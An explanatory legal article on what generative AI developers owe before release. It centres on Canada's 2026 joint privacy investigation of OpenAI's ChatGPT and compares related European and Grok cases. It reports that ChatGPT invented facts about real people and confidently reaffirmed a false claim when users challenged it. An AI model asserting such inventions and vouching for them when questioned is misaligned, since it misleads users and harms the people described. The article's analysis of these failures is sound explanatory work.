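# Pre-deployment testing and accuracy obligations for developers of generative AI models

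## What is a developer accountable for before it releases a generative model?

Pre-deployment obligations are the legal duties that an AI developer must meet before it first releases a model to the public or to customers. They concern what the developer tested, what it measured and which policies it had in place. Generative models produce text, images or other content in response to a prompt. The accuracy of that content matters legally, especially when it is about real people, because privacy laws in many countries require organisations to keep personal information accurate.

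OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2026, one federal and three provincial privacy regulators in Canada faulted the company for not first establishing how accurate the chatbot was about people. They explained their reasons in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), hereafter the Canadian report. OpenAI disagreed and maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects.

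### Why fluent text can be false

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a generative model for text. The model works with tokens, which are numerical codes for words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models the Canadian regulators examined, more than 99% of this text came from publicly accessible sources, including social media and discussion forums. In the second stage, called fine-tuning, people write example answers and rank the model's own answers, and the developer uses both to make the responses more useful and less harmful. When a user enters a prompt, the model generates one token at a time, based on the prompt and its output so far. Each token is often, but not always, the most likely one.

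This basic procedure does not look up facts. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that the most likely next word may not be the most accurate one. Suppose a user asks for the biography of a physician who barely appears in the training data. The model can still complete "studied medicine at" with the name of a university, because physicians' biographies usually continue that way, and the sentence will read as smoothly as a true one. In a similar case from the investigators' own tests, ChatGPT falsely linked an academic to a research project and confirmed the link when asked.

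A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The Canadian regulators treat a hallucination about an identifiable individual as personal information, so privacy law covers invented claims about a person as well as true ones that leak from the training data.

Some of this error follows from the mathematics. A language model is a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and a model that gives every sequence some chance of appearing must sometimes produce false ones. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a model that predicts text well should hallucinate at some rate even under ideal conditions, because prediction and generation have different aims. A good predictor should offer both "sandwich" and "salad" after the word "tuna", but after "was born in", several continuations may be plausible even though only one is true.

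No developer can promise a generative model that never errs, but how often it errs depends in part on decisions the developer makes before release. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that training and evaluation reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for declining to answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining earns zero. A developer who optimises for such a test therefore ends up with a model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, propose changing how established tests are scored rather than adding new tests for hallucination.

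### Where the accountability and accuracy principles come from

The principles of accuracy and accountability go back to 1980, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, adopted privacy guidelines with eight "basic principles". Under these, personal data should be accurate, complete and up to date to the extent that their purposes require. The data controller, meaning whoever decides on the contents and use of the data, should be "accountable for complying with measures which give effect to the principles". Accountability has always concerned the measures an organisation takes as well as the outcomes.

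The 2013 revision of the OECD's privacy guidelines kept the basic principles and, according to the OECD, spelled out what it means to be an accountable organisation. A controller should now have a privacy management programme suited to the scale and sensitivity of its operations, with safeguards based on a risk assessment. It should also be ready to demonstrate that programme when a regulator asks.

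The guidelines are recommendations to governments, and national laws turned them into duties for companies. Canada's federal private-sector privacy law is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000), or PIPEDA. Its ten principles come from a national standard, the Model Code for the Protection of Personal Information. Accountability, which was last in the OECD's list, is Principle 1 in PIPEDA and makes an organisation "responsible for personal information under its control". The organisation must name someone to answer for its compliance and implement policies and practices to carry out the other principles, including procedures for protecting information, handling complaints and training staff. Principle 6, on accuracy, requires personal information to be "as accurate, complete, and up-to-date as is necessary" for its purposes.

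The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a similar pair of rules. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and obliges controllers to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for complying with this and the other principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, which places the burden of proof on the controller. A developer without records of what it did would struggle to demonstrate compliance, even if its model turned out to be good.

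These provisions apply before release because a developer typically collects personal information when it assembles its training data, well before the public can use the model. None of them mentions generative models, prescribes a test or refers to a release date. OpenAI argued that Canadian law could not govern anything it did before 30 November 2022, since it had no establishment or employees in Canada until then. The regulators rejected this in the Canadian report, reasoning that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from the personal information of people in Canada and that this work was "inextricably connected to the commercial activity of deploying this service". The GDPR is more explicit about timing. Article 25 requires a controller to put safeguards in place both when it decides how it will process data and during the processing.

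In Canada, a developer also cannot excuse a failure to comply with PIPEDA by showing that it followed industry standards or acted out of practical necessity. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Interpretation Bulletin* on accountability, which is non-binding guidance, cites a 2010 Federal Court judgment, *Nammo v. TransUnion*, for both points. A developer whose testing falls short of PIPEDA therefore cannot defend itself by showing that its competitors tested just as little.

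### Four sources of duty

Privacy law is one of several bodies of law that apply to a release, and they differ in who enforces them and when they take effect.

| Source of duty | What the developer must do | Who enforces it | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy law | Keep personal information accurate enough for its purposes, and answer for how it handles that information | Privacy regulators, and courts | The duty starts before release; enforcement usually comes after |
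| AI-specific law | Carry out or document specified tests and assessments | AI regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office | Largely before release, with some continuing duties |
| Consumer-protection law | Avoid misleading claims about the product | Consumer and competition authorities, such as the US Federal Trade Commission | After a claim, though the evidence for it should already exist |
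| Liability to injured people | Compensate for harm | Courts, when an injured person sues | After the harm |

Privacy regulators may not enforce a developer's duties until years after a model's release. Canada's federal commissioner opened an investigation of OpenAI in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, and the four regulators published their findings three years later. By then OpenAI had retired both models, GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025. The regulators judged what the company should have done before November 2022, and they did not delay any release. Regulators' powers also differ by jurisdiction. Under PIPEDA the federal commissioner makes recommendations, and only the Federal Court can issue a binding order. European data protection authorities can issue orders themselves, and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaching the GDPR's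 basic principles.

In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the operator of an online marketplace must check some advertisements before publishing them. In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace run by Russmedia, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The court held that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement. Such an operator must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person concerned. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person concerned has explicitly consented or another exception applies. The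 rules on sensitive data applied even though the advertisement was false.

How far the judgment applies to generative models is unsettled. The case did not involve AI, and a commentary on LexBlog warns against drawing wide inferences from its unusual facts. An operator can inspect an advertisement before publishing it, but a developer cannot read all of a chatbot's answers in advance because the model generates them in response to prompts. The developer can test a sample of answers before release and filter others as the model generates them.

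AI-specific laws regulate a model or its use, whether or not personal information is involved. The EU's AI Act generally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document how it tested the model and the results. Canada's regulators had no such statute to apply to ChatGPT and relied on privacy law alone. In the *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* on the investigation, the commissioner said current laws already apply to AI but updated ones would help.

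Under consumer-protection law, a developer's obligations depend mainly on what it tells its customers. The US Federal Trade Commission expects a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Canada's Competition Act requires claims about a product's performance to be based on adequate and proper testing, and the company must prove that it did the testing. A developer therefore needs evidence that its model is reliable before advertising it as such. A developer that makes no such claim faces less risk under these rules, even if its model makes errors.

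Injured people, rather than regulators, bring liability claims. If a chatbot falsely says that someone committed a crime, that person might sue the developer for defamation or negligence. In a negligence case, the court would ask whether the developer took reasonable care, so its testing would be relevant. The GDPR gives people a separate right to compensation. The woman in the Russmedia case won €7,000 at first instance but lost on appeal. The case then reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which interprets EU law and left the outcome to the Romanian courts. The four sources can overlap, so one false biography could lead to a privacy complaint, a lawsuit and, if the developer had advertised the model's accuracy, a consumer case.

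### Duty of result and duty of process

A duty of result requires the developer to achieve a particular outcome, in this case that the model's output is accurate enough. A duty of process requires the developer to take certain steps, such as testing the model, recording the results and assigning responsibility for acting on them. French law has long made a similar distinction between obligations of result and obligations of means.

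Suppose one developer tests nothing, and by luck its model makes no serious mistakes about anyone. Another tests for months and corrects what it finds, but its model still falsely accuses a teacher of theft after release. Only the second developer has broken the law under a pure duty of result, and only the first under a pure duty of process. The teacher can prove a bad result with a copy of the model's answer, but proving a bad process requires the developer's files or evidence that it kept none.

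There is a good case for judging developers by results. The teacher's reputation suffers equally whether the developer tested for a year or not at all, and a company can produce a lot of paperwork without improving its model. But no developer of a language model can guarantee the result. The Canadian regulators partly accepted this, writing in their report that the law does not require outputs to be 100% accurate and that it may be "difficult, or almost impossible" to guarantee that a known error never reappears. Another advantage of a duty of process is that a developer can meet it, and a regulator can check it, before anyone is harmed.

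Privacy laws mix duties to achieve a result with duties to take reasonable steps. PIPEDA's accuracy principle is worded as a required result, yet the Canadian regulators asked whether OpenAI had taken "reasonable steps". The GDPR requires accurate data and, in the same clause, reasonable steps to correct errors. The two duties can also apply separately, as they did in Quebec, where the private-sector law ties accuracy to decisions about a person. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder*, the province's regulator made no finding on accuracy, but it still upheld the complaint on accountability.

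Measurement connects the two duties. If information must be as accurate as its purpose requires, someone has to compare how accurate the model is with how accurate it needs to be. More error is acceptable in a wedding speech than in an assessment of a job applicant. But without an accuracy baseline, a level of accuracy that the developer measured before release, the developer cannot make the comparison for either use. It may still have met its duty of result, but it cannot know that, and under a law such as the GDPR it cannot prove it.

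## What did the Canadian regulators find missing when ChatGPT was released?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had no accuracy baseline for personal information and no formal policy on how long to keep the personal information it had collected to build the chatbot. The four Canadian regulators singled out these two gaps when they found that OpenAI had breached the accountability principle. That principle does not mention testing, so the regulators had to infer from more general wording that developers have a duty to measure accuracy before release. No court has yet ruled on that inference.

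### How the regulators investigated

In April 2023 the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada opened an investigation into a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed the complainant's personal information without consent. A month later it closed the complaint and began a joint investigation with the regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta, on the regulators' own initiative. The regulators said they wanted to pool their expertise and avoid duplicating work for themselves and OpenAI. The inquiry expanded from consent to seven issues, including accuracy, retention and accountability.

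The regulators examined only GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its release, and GPT-4, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023. They left out later models, image and video generators, and applications that OpenAI's customers build. But they noted that their findings might be relevant to OpenAI's other models and services if the company developed them similarly.

Much of the evidence came from OpenAI, which sent extensive written submissions through its lawyers, including results of internal evaluations. Investigators interviewed several OpenAI employees in San Francisco, online and at the federal office in Gatineau, Quebec. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they also tested both models in the federal office's laboratory as ordinary users would. They created accounts, noted how often ChatGPT warned about inaccuracy, exported their data and explored whom OpenAI treated as a public figure. They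 used news articles and published studies only for illustration and context.

The regulators ran their laboratory tests a year or more after ChatGPT's release, so they relied on OpenAI's answers to learn what it had measured beforehand. They asked for any internal report or statistical analysis on the accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's responses. After further questions, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners reported, OpenAI confirmed that it had made no such general assessment for either model. The regulators' own tests found examples of errors but did not produce an error rate, so they did not establish what an assessment would have shown.

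The regulators then sent OpenAI a preliminary report with their reasoning and recommendations, and met the company several times to discuss it. OpenAI disputed the findings and described new safeguards, which it had applied only to models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators therefore found breaches in the development of the older models and considered whether the safeguards on the newer ones resolved the complaint.

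### The accountability finding

Accountability was the last of the seven issues, and the regulators built their answer partly on the other six. They first credited OpenAI with several structures:

- a Governance Risk and Compliance team, which worked with the security and legal teams to train staff on privacy, security and how to escalate incidents;
- an external privacy officer, published privacy terms and procedures for complaints and inquiries;
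- measures to reduce risk at various stages of developing and deploying its models;
- security procedures to protect personal information throughout its life cycle;
- red-teaming, in which people or AI systems search a new system for risks in a structured way.

Some of these measures came after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI created the compliance team during the investigation and announced a network of outside experts for red-teaming in September 2023, ten months after the release. The list gives no start dates for the other measures. The regulators called the measures "steps in the right direction", then discussed what OpenAI had lacked at release.

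The regulators wrote that OpenAI "indiscriminately" collected the personal information of millions of people in Canada, trained ChatGPT on it, and deployed the service without first establishing how accurate its outputs about people were. OpenAI instead took what they called a remedial approach, correcting systemic accuracy problems when they came to light. It also had no retention policy for the personal information behind its models when it deployed the service.

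OpenAI had data management policies for trade secrets, sensitive business information and customer data, but while the regulators gathered evidence it was still working on its retention policy for personal information, which would set out how long to keep the information and when to destroy it. When users deleted their accounts, OpenAI erased the associated data within 30 days, with limited exceptions, and it stored conversations used for training for up to three years. It had no schedule for deleting the raw text it had collected from websites, which it kept "as long as necessary to train successive iterations of OpenAI's models".

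OpenAI kept the raw text because a fixed dataset lets researchers repeat a training run under different settings, examine how the data affected the results and improve their filters. The regulators worried that such a large store of personal information would attract attackers, and that some of the web pages in it had since changed or disappeared. Keeping old pages can affect accuracy, because a model trained on them can repeat claims about people that the pages' owners have since corrected. OpenAI said it periodically reviewed whether it still needed the data, but gave the regulators no internal policy or other document to support this.

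The regulators found that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without processes to comply with privacy law and to mitigate "risks that were known at the time", and they also cited a cofounder's remark about "limited evaluations". They concluded that OpenAI had exposed people to risks that included data breaches, inaccurate information and discrimination. They did not need to show that these gaps had harmed a particular person. Diane McLeod, Alberta's Information and Privacy Commissioner, said in her office's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) that OpenAI "did not appear to turn its mind adequately to privacy compliance".

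### Did Canadian law apply before the release?

OpenAI's main objection was that Canadian law did not apply to anything it did before 30 November 2022. If the regulators had accepted this, they could not have examined how OpenAI collected its original training data or built the first version of ChatGPT.

PIPEDA applies to a foreign organisation with a "real and substantial connection" to Canada, which an online business can have without being physically present. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners said that OpenAI had paying users in Canada, that its terms of service applied to them, and that personal information flowed across the border. Most of those facts concern the period after release. For the period before release, the regulators relied on the connection between OpenAI's use of Canadians' personal information to develop ChatGPT, which it acknowledged,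 and its commercial offering of the service. They added that OpenAI had kept the datasets and was still training models on them.

The argument for a connection to Canada is that OpenAI went on to offer ChatGPT there, so the work of building it counts as part of that business. This argument would be harder to apply to a developer that trained a model on Canadians' information but never offered it in Canada. Quebec's regulator also considered that an invasion of privacy occurs where the affected person lives, so the person's residence in Quebec is a sufficient link. That reasoning could cover even a developer that never offered its model in Canada.

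The objection is also weaker against the accountability finding than against the findings on how OpenAI collected its training data. OpenAI had gathered the original data before 30 November 2022, the day it made ChatGPT available in Canada without knowing how accurate the chatbot was about people. A court could accept that Canadian law did not apply to OpenAI's earlier work and still ask whether the company was ready to release the product.

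OpenAI raised two narrower objections. It argued that the privacy laws do not cover outputs that users generate for personal or domestic purposes, which would have excluded many false biographies from the regulators' authority. The regulators answered that the exemption protects individuals, and that OpenAI was an organisation running a commercial service. OpenAI also argued that the federal and British Columbia offices could not both have authority, since the province's act does not apply where the federal one does. The regulators pointed to a federal order that exempts organisations from PIPEDA for activity within British Columbia. They also cited a 2026 decision in which the province's Court of Appeal confirmed the provincial office's authority in another joint investigation, of Clearview AI. An application to appeal that decision to the Supreme Court of Canada was pending when the OpenAI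 findings came out.

### Why the four offices reached different results

All four offices found that OpenAI had breached the accountability rules in their own statutes. They differed on accuracy and on whether OpenAI's later measures were enough. "Conditionally resolved" in the table means that the regulator upheld the complaint but accepted the company's measures and commitments, provided it carries them out.

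| Office | Accountability | Accuracy | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Breach | Breach | Conditionally resolved |
| Alberta | Breach | Breach | Unresolved because of consent |
| British Columbia | Breach | Breach, but only for outputs used in a decision about the person or disclosed to another organisation | Unresolved because of consent |
| Quebec | Breach | No finding | Accountability, purposes and individual rights conditionally resolved; consent and retention unresolved |

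The regulators reached different overall results mainly because of consent. Alberta's and British Columbia's statutes are more specific than PIPEDA, and both provincial offices concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, the consent those statutes require for data it had scraped from websites. Better testing or governance would not fix the lack of consent. The federal office read PIPEDA more flexibly, weighing privacy against businesses' need to use personal information, and accepted OpenAI's commitments.

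The offices also disagreed about retention. OpenAI adopted a formal retention policy during the investigation, and it proposed to keep retired training datasets in a locked archive so that it could demonstrate the validity of past research. The federal office accepted this for datasets that OpenAI collects lawfully in future, subject to conditions such as regular reviews. Quebec's regulator did not accept it, because the province's act requires an organisation to destroy or anonymise information once it has served its purpose, and OpenAI had not specifically told users about the archive.

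All four Canadian regulators faulted OpenAI for not establishing how accurate ChatGPT was before releasing it. Quebec's regulator made no accuracy finding, though, because, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, it did not think the evidence showed that ChatGPT had used inaccurate information to make decisions about people.

Failing to measure accuracy may not be enough for a breach on its own. Quebec's act also requires organisations to have policies on keeping and destroying personal information, and Quebec's regulator found that OpenAI's policies fell short. The regulator could have found a breach of accountability on that ground alone. The regulators did not say how much weight they gave each gap, or whether either would have been enough alone.

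### What the offices can enforce

If a company refuses to follow the federal office's recommendations, the commissioner can ask the Federal Court for an order. Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over 'right to be forgotten' case* describes the commissioner doing so after Google declined to remove certain search results.

The three provincial offices can issue orders themselves. Quebec's regulator can also impose administrative penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. In Alberta and British Columbia, an organisation faces a fine, of at most C$100,000, only if a court convicts it of an offence. None of the offices announced an order or penalty against OpenAI with the May 2026 findings. Alberta and British Columbia concluded that OpenAI had built its models on data for which it could not obtain consent, but they joined the shared recommendations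 and agreed to monitor its progress. Quebec's regulator reserved the right to issue orders later.

If the federal commissioner took the accountability finding to court, the investigation's findings would not be enough by themselves. In 2023 the Federal Court dismissed the commissioner's application against Facebook over users' consent to sharing data with outside apps. According to Mondaq's *Facebook Federal Court of Appeal clarifies requirements for consent under PIPEDA*, the judge found an evidentiary vacuum because the commissioner had neither compelled evidence from Facebook nor called an expert on what it could have done differently. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in September 2024, according to EverythingGP's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear Facebook privacy case* (2025). The Supreme Court of Canada heard Facebook's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved its decision,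 according to its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*.

OpenAI has confirmed that it made no general assessment of ChatGPT's accuracy about people, so a case about the missing baseline would start from firmer facts. The parties would dispute whether the law required such an assessment. The Facebook ruling suggests that the commissioner would benefit from expert testimony on what a developer could have measured in 2022.

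The federal office has little reason to go to court for now, since it accepted OpenAI's commitments. The company's deadlines fell in August and November 2026, three and six months after publication. OpenAI also promised to send the regulators quarterly reports, with corroborating evidence, until it has met every commitment. It did not promise to publish these reports, and none appears to have become public by early December 2026. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether OpenAI has met the conditions on which the federal office resolved the complaint.

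The federal office still relies on voluntary commitments in other cases. In its *Compliance Letter to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2026), published in December, Meta agreed to change how it handles hacked and disabled accounts, and the commissioner suspended an investigation in return. The commissioner can resume it if Meta fails to meet its commitments and does not correct the problem within 30 days of written notice.

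### How a general duty became a duty to measure

The regulators gave only a few sentences to the step from accountability to measurement. Spelled out with the help of their findings on accuracy, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An organisation must have policies and practices that put the other privacy principles into effect.
2. One of these principles requires personal information to be as accurate as its purposes demand.
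3. OpenAI allowed people to use ChatGPT for many purposes, which demand different levels of accuracy.
4. Without knowing how accurate the outputs are about people, neither OpenAI nor its users can judge whether they are accurate enough for a given purpose.
5. OpenAI knew that its models could generate false statements.
6. It therefore needed some way of establishing their accuracy before it released them, and it had none.

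The last step is the most open to challenge, because the law requires practices that achieve compliance, and measuring accuracy is only one such practice. A developer could instead train its model to refuse questions about private individuals, attach a source to every claim about a person, or prohibit uses in which errors would do serious harm. If those measures worked, the developer might comply without calculating an overall accuracy rate. But it would still have to test whether they worked, so the argument for some testing before release is stronger than the argument for measuring overall accuracy.

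The regulators asked OpenAI to establish the general level of accuracy of personal information in ChatGPT's outputs, or have a qualified third party do so, within six months of the final report, so that users could decide whether an answer was accurate enough for their purposes. The recommendations did not include a general rule about testing before release. The regulators set no minimum score, prescribed no method and did not ask the company to repeat the assessment before each new model. They did say they expected OpenAI to build privacy into its future products from the design stage.

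It is also unclear whether the missing measurement was itself a breach. The regulators wrote that "the various defaults identified in this report demonstrated a lack of accountability". On that wording, the lack of accountability consisted of the other breaches, so a developer that complied with every other principle would also comply with this one. But the regulators also singled out the missing accuracy level and the missing retention policy, and criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without the necessary processes. This suggests that a developer could breach the accountability principle by failing to prepare, even if its model turned out to be accurate enough.

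A developer in OpenAI's position could fairly object that it was being judged in hindsight, since PIPEDA did not explicitly require anyone in 2022 to measure how often a chatbot was wrong about people. McLeod answers that Canadian privacy law had applied to the private sector for nearly two decades by then. The long-standing duty to have suitable practices had not been applied to a language model before, and a court would have to decide whether its general wording gave enough warning.

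### What the finding means for other developers

In *Canadian privacy regulators release landmark joint investigation findings on OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, the Canadian law firm MLT Aikins already treats the finding as a general rule. It advises that organisations "must assess and disclose accuracy limitations before deployment" and have retention and accountability frameworks in place before launch. The federal commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, was more cautious. In the statement issued with the findings by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, he said he expected them to inform the design of other AI-powered technologies.

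The finding does not bind other developers. *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (Canadian Privacy Law Blog, 2026) makes a similar point about guidance the federal office released in October: the commissioner can publish an interpretation of PIPEDA but cannot create new legal obligations by doing so. The finding still matters in practice because any developer that offers a chatbot across Canada answers to the same four offices, three of which can issue orders.

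The reasoning applies most clearly to a developer like OpenAI, whose general-purpose chatbot was trained on large amounts of personal information, is known to produce made-up facts and can be used for almost anything. It applies less clearly to a model that only completes computer code, because users would seldom ask it about people. It is harder to say whether the reasoning applies to a company that builds a hiring tool on another developer's model. The regulators excluded such customers from the investigation, although a hiring tool's errors about people could do great harm.

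A month after the OpenAI findings, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada decided a second case about a generative model. From late December 2025, people used Grok, a chatbot developed by xAI and available on the social network X, to generate sexualised deepfakes (fabricated images) of real people, including children. In *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the office found that the companies had neither valid consent nor an appropriate purpose. The companies argued that users were primarily responsible for what they generated, but the office held the companies accountable because they had developed, deployed and hosted the tool.

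xAI also failed to prepare before releasing Grok Imagine. According to MLT Aikins' *What the OPC’s Grok decision means for your organization*, it launched the image generator in July 2025 but did not complete the impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people's privacy, until March 2026. Samra, writing for the law firm Gowling WLG, reads the decision as a signal that developers may need to consider foreseeable misuse of a system as well as its intended use. The federal office declined to treat the complaint as resolved because the companies had not shown that their new safeguards worked.

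Both cases press developers to have evidence about their models, but the office framed the Grok case around consent and appropriate purpose and did not treat the accountability principle as a separate issue. The Grok case therefore only indirectly supports the argument that this principle requires developers to measure accuracy before release.

In July 2026 the federal government introduced a bill for a new private-sector privacy statute, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Gittens, Poirier and colleagues (2026), who compare the bill with existing laws in *A Comparison of the PPCDA, PIPEDA, Quebec's Privacy Act and PIPA*, see it as a sign that Canada's private-sector privacy rules may soon change significantly.

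## How accurate does the law require a model to be?

Neither the GDPR nor any of the four Canadian privacy statutes sets a minimum accuracy percentage. Most of them require personal information to be accurate enough for its purpose, so a false sentence about someone may be acceptable in one use and unlawful in another. A lender can apply that standard to credit files it keeps for a single known purpose, but the standard is harder to apply to a chatbot because the developer releases it before users decide what to do with its answers.

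### The four Canadian standards

| Statute | What the organisation must do | Which information it covers |
|---|---|---|
| PIPEDA (federal) | Keep information as accurate, complete and up to date as its purposes require | Personal information generally |
| Alberta | Make a reasonable effort to ensure information is accurate and complete, as far as is reasonable for the organisation's purposes | Information the organisation collects, uses or discloses |
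| British Columbia | Make a reasonable effort to ensure information is accurate and complete | Information the organisation collects and is likely to use in a decision affecting the person, or to disclose to another organisation |
| Quebec | Ensure information is accurate and up to date | Information the organisation holds, when it is used in a decision about the person |

The accuracy rules in British Columbia and Quebec suit conventional files, in which a false entry does most of its damage when someone uses it to make a decision. But a chatbot can damage a person's reputation without any decision being made, for example by falsely telling a neighbour that the person took bribes. Quebec's rule would not cover that answer, and British Columbia's might not either, since the neighbour is not an organisation.

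OpenAI would have some room to contest British Columbia's finding in court. The province's act refers to decisions that the organisation itself makes, but OpenAI's users assess the tenants and job applicants. The act also covers information that an organisation has "collected", and OpenAI could argue that its model generated a false claim rather than collecting it. The second half of the finding, on disclosure to other organisations, avoids the problem about decisions because businesses also use ChatGPT. PIPEDA and Alberta's act have no such limits on decisions or on who receives the information, so the main dispute under those laws was over purpose.

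### Whose purpose counts?

OpenAI told the regulators that it uses personal information to develop and deploy models that produce relevant text, and that researchers across the field were working to make such models more factually accurate. If the only purpose is to produce plausible text, a fluent but false biography fulfils that purpose, and the accuracy principle requires almost nothing.

The regulators instead looked at what OpenAI allows people to do with ChatGPT. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its partners, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment and finance without human review, but did not prohibit using ChatGPT to support such decisions. The policies also allowed tailored legal or medical advice if a licensed professional was appropriately involved, and users could ask for a biography of a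 real person.

The regulators expected less accuracy in a wedding speech or birthday invitation than in an answer used to help assess a housing or job application. A mistake in a speech may cause embarrassment, but a false statement about an applicant could deprive that person of a home or a job.

The wording of Alberta's act gives OpenAI's position some support, since it refers to "the organization's purposes" rather than those of its customers. A developer also cannot know why someone has asked about a particular person, so if it had to meet the standard of the most demanding permitted use, it might have to refuse many harmless questions.

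Even so, the regulators had the better argument. OpenAI decides which uses to permit and earns money from them. If a company could define its purpose as producing text, a credit bureau could define its purpose as producing reports, and neither would have to be accurate. Alberta's office found a breach despite the wording of the province's act.

A model's purpose also affects the choice of training data. The regulators considered social media and discussion forums a poor source for models that answer factual questions, because people there post subjective or biased opinions about one another. The same posts might be harmless in a model that only helps novelists write dialogue.

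### Could users judge the answers for themselves?

Because people use the same chatbot for many purposes, the regulators wanted users to be able to judge whether an answer is good enough for their purpose. OpenAI said it already warned users prominently in ChatGPT and in its terms of use, privacy policy and help pages. The investigators tested those warnings and found them inadequate.

The permanent disclaimer read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." It appeared in small grey type at the bottom of the page, below the prompt box, rather than beside the answer. The regulators thought many users might miss it.

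Some answers included their own warnings, such as a reference to the model's last update or advice to check news sources, but ChatGPT did not add these by default. In some tests, the warnings appeared in the first answers but not in later ones, even after the user had logged out and returned to the conversation. They mostly warned that an answer might be out of date, not that it might be invented.

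ChatGPT's often authoritative tone made the problem worse, because its answers mixed true statements with false ones. Challenging an answer was not a reliable way to check it, as the investigators saw when ChatGPT reaffirmed its false claim about an academic's research. The regulators also cited professionals who had relied on false answers at work, some of whom had asked ChatGPT whether the information was accurate and received a confident yes.

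Users could rarely check the answers against sources, because GPT-3.5 never gave any and GPT-4 gave links only when it searched the web. Without a source, a user could not tell whether a claim came from a newspaper or a forum post, or was made up. Web search had a drawback for privacy, however, because GPT-4 with search disclosed more personal information than GPT-3.5 when the investigators put the same questions to both. OpenAI did not explain in detail how the model chose its sources.

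Suppose a landlord asks ChatGPT about a prospective tenant and reads that a previous landlord evicted the tenant for damaging a flat. To use this answer responsibly, they would need to know how often such claims are wrong, that this one needs checking, and where to check it. OpenAI had not measured how often ChatGPT was wrong about people, although its general tests had found 20% to 50% of answers inaccurate, depending on the model and subject. OpenAI gave users only a faint warning to check answers, and usually no source. Its policies require human review for high-stakes decisions, but that offers little protection if the reviewer cannot tell a true answer from a false one.

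Publishing an error rate would only partly help the landlord, who would learn how often ChatGPT is wrong about people in general but not whether it is wrong about this tenant. A link to a tribunal's record would be more useful. The accuracy principle is meant to protect the tenant, who would probably never see the disclaimer or the answer.

The federal office conditionally resolved the accuracy complaint because OpenAI had since added a web search feature that cites its sources and begun to publish test results on how accurate its newer models are about people. The office welcomed web search but noted that it is not always active and so does not fully address the problem. OpenAI also agreed to publicise its help article, *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, in a blog post for Canadians. The current version of the article warns that ChatGPT may sound confident when it is wrong, and advises people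 to treat its responses as a first draft. The article is clearer than the grey disclaimer but does not give an error rate.

### How European regulators treat accuracy

The GDPR's accuracy rule also depends on purpose, because the duty to erase or correct applies to data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". The United Kingdom kept this wording after leaving the EU.

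In May 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published a report by its ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce had coordinated the authorities' separate investigations of OpenAI. According to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the Irish law firm William Fry, the taskforce partly accepted OpenAI's position that it processes the data to train a model, not to provide accurate information. But the taskforce also thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's outputs as factually accurate, including those about individuals.

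The taskforce said OpenAI should tell users that answers come from a probabilistic process, have limited reliability and may be biased or made up. According to Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024), the taskforce found such measures useful for preventing misunderstanding but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". It also warned controllers against using terms and conditions to shift responsibility for compliance onto individuals.

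These views were preliminary. Reuters reported that the national investigations were still under way and that the taskforce described its findings as a "common denominator" among the authorities. The taskforce did not name an acceptable error rate or say which measures would be enough. BABL AI's *EDPB Taskforce Report Highlights GDPR Compliance Issues for ChatGPT*, an updated post on a company blog, says that no new binding guidance has replaced the taskforce's conclusions.

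*Generative AI third call for evidence*, published by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in April 2024, separates two meanings of accuracy. In data protection law, accuracy means that information about a person is correct and, where necessary, up to date. Statistical accuracy is how often a model's outputs are right. The law does not require 100% statistical accuracy, and the level a model needs depends on its use.

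The ICO says a model that suggests storylines to game designers may attach invented facts to real people, because nobody needs those facts to be true. But when a model summarises customers' complaints, it says, the summary must both reflect the documents and be correct about the customer.

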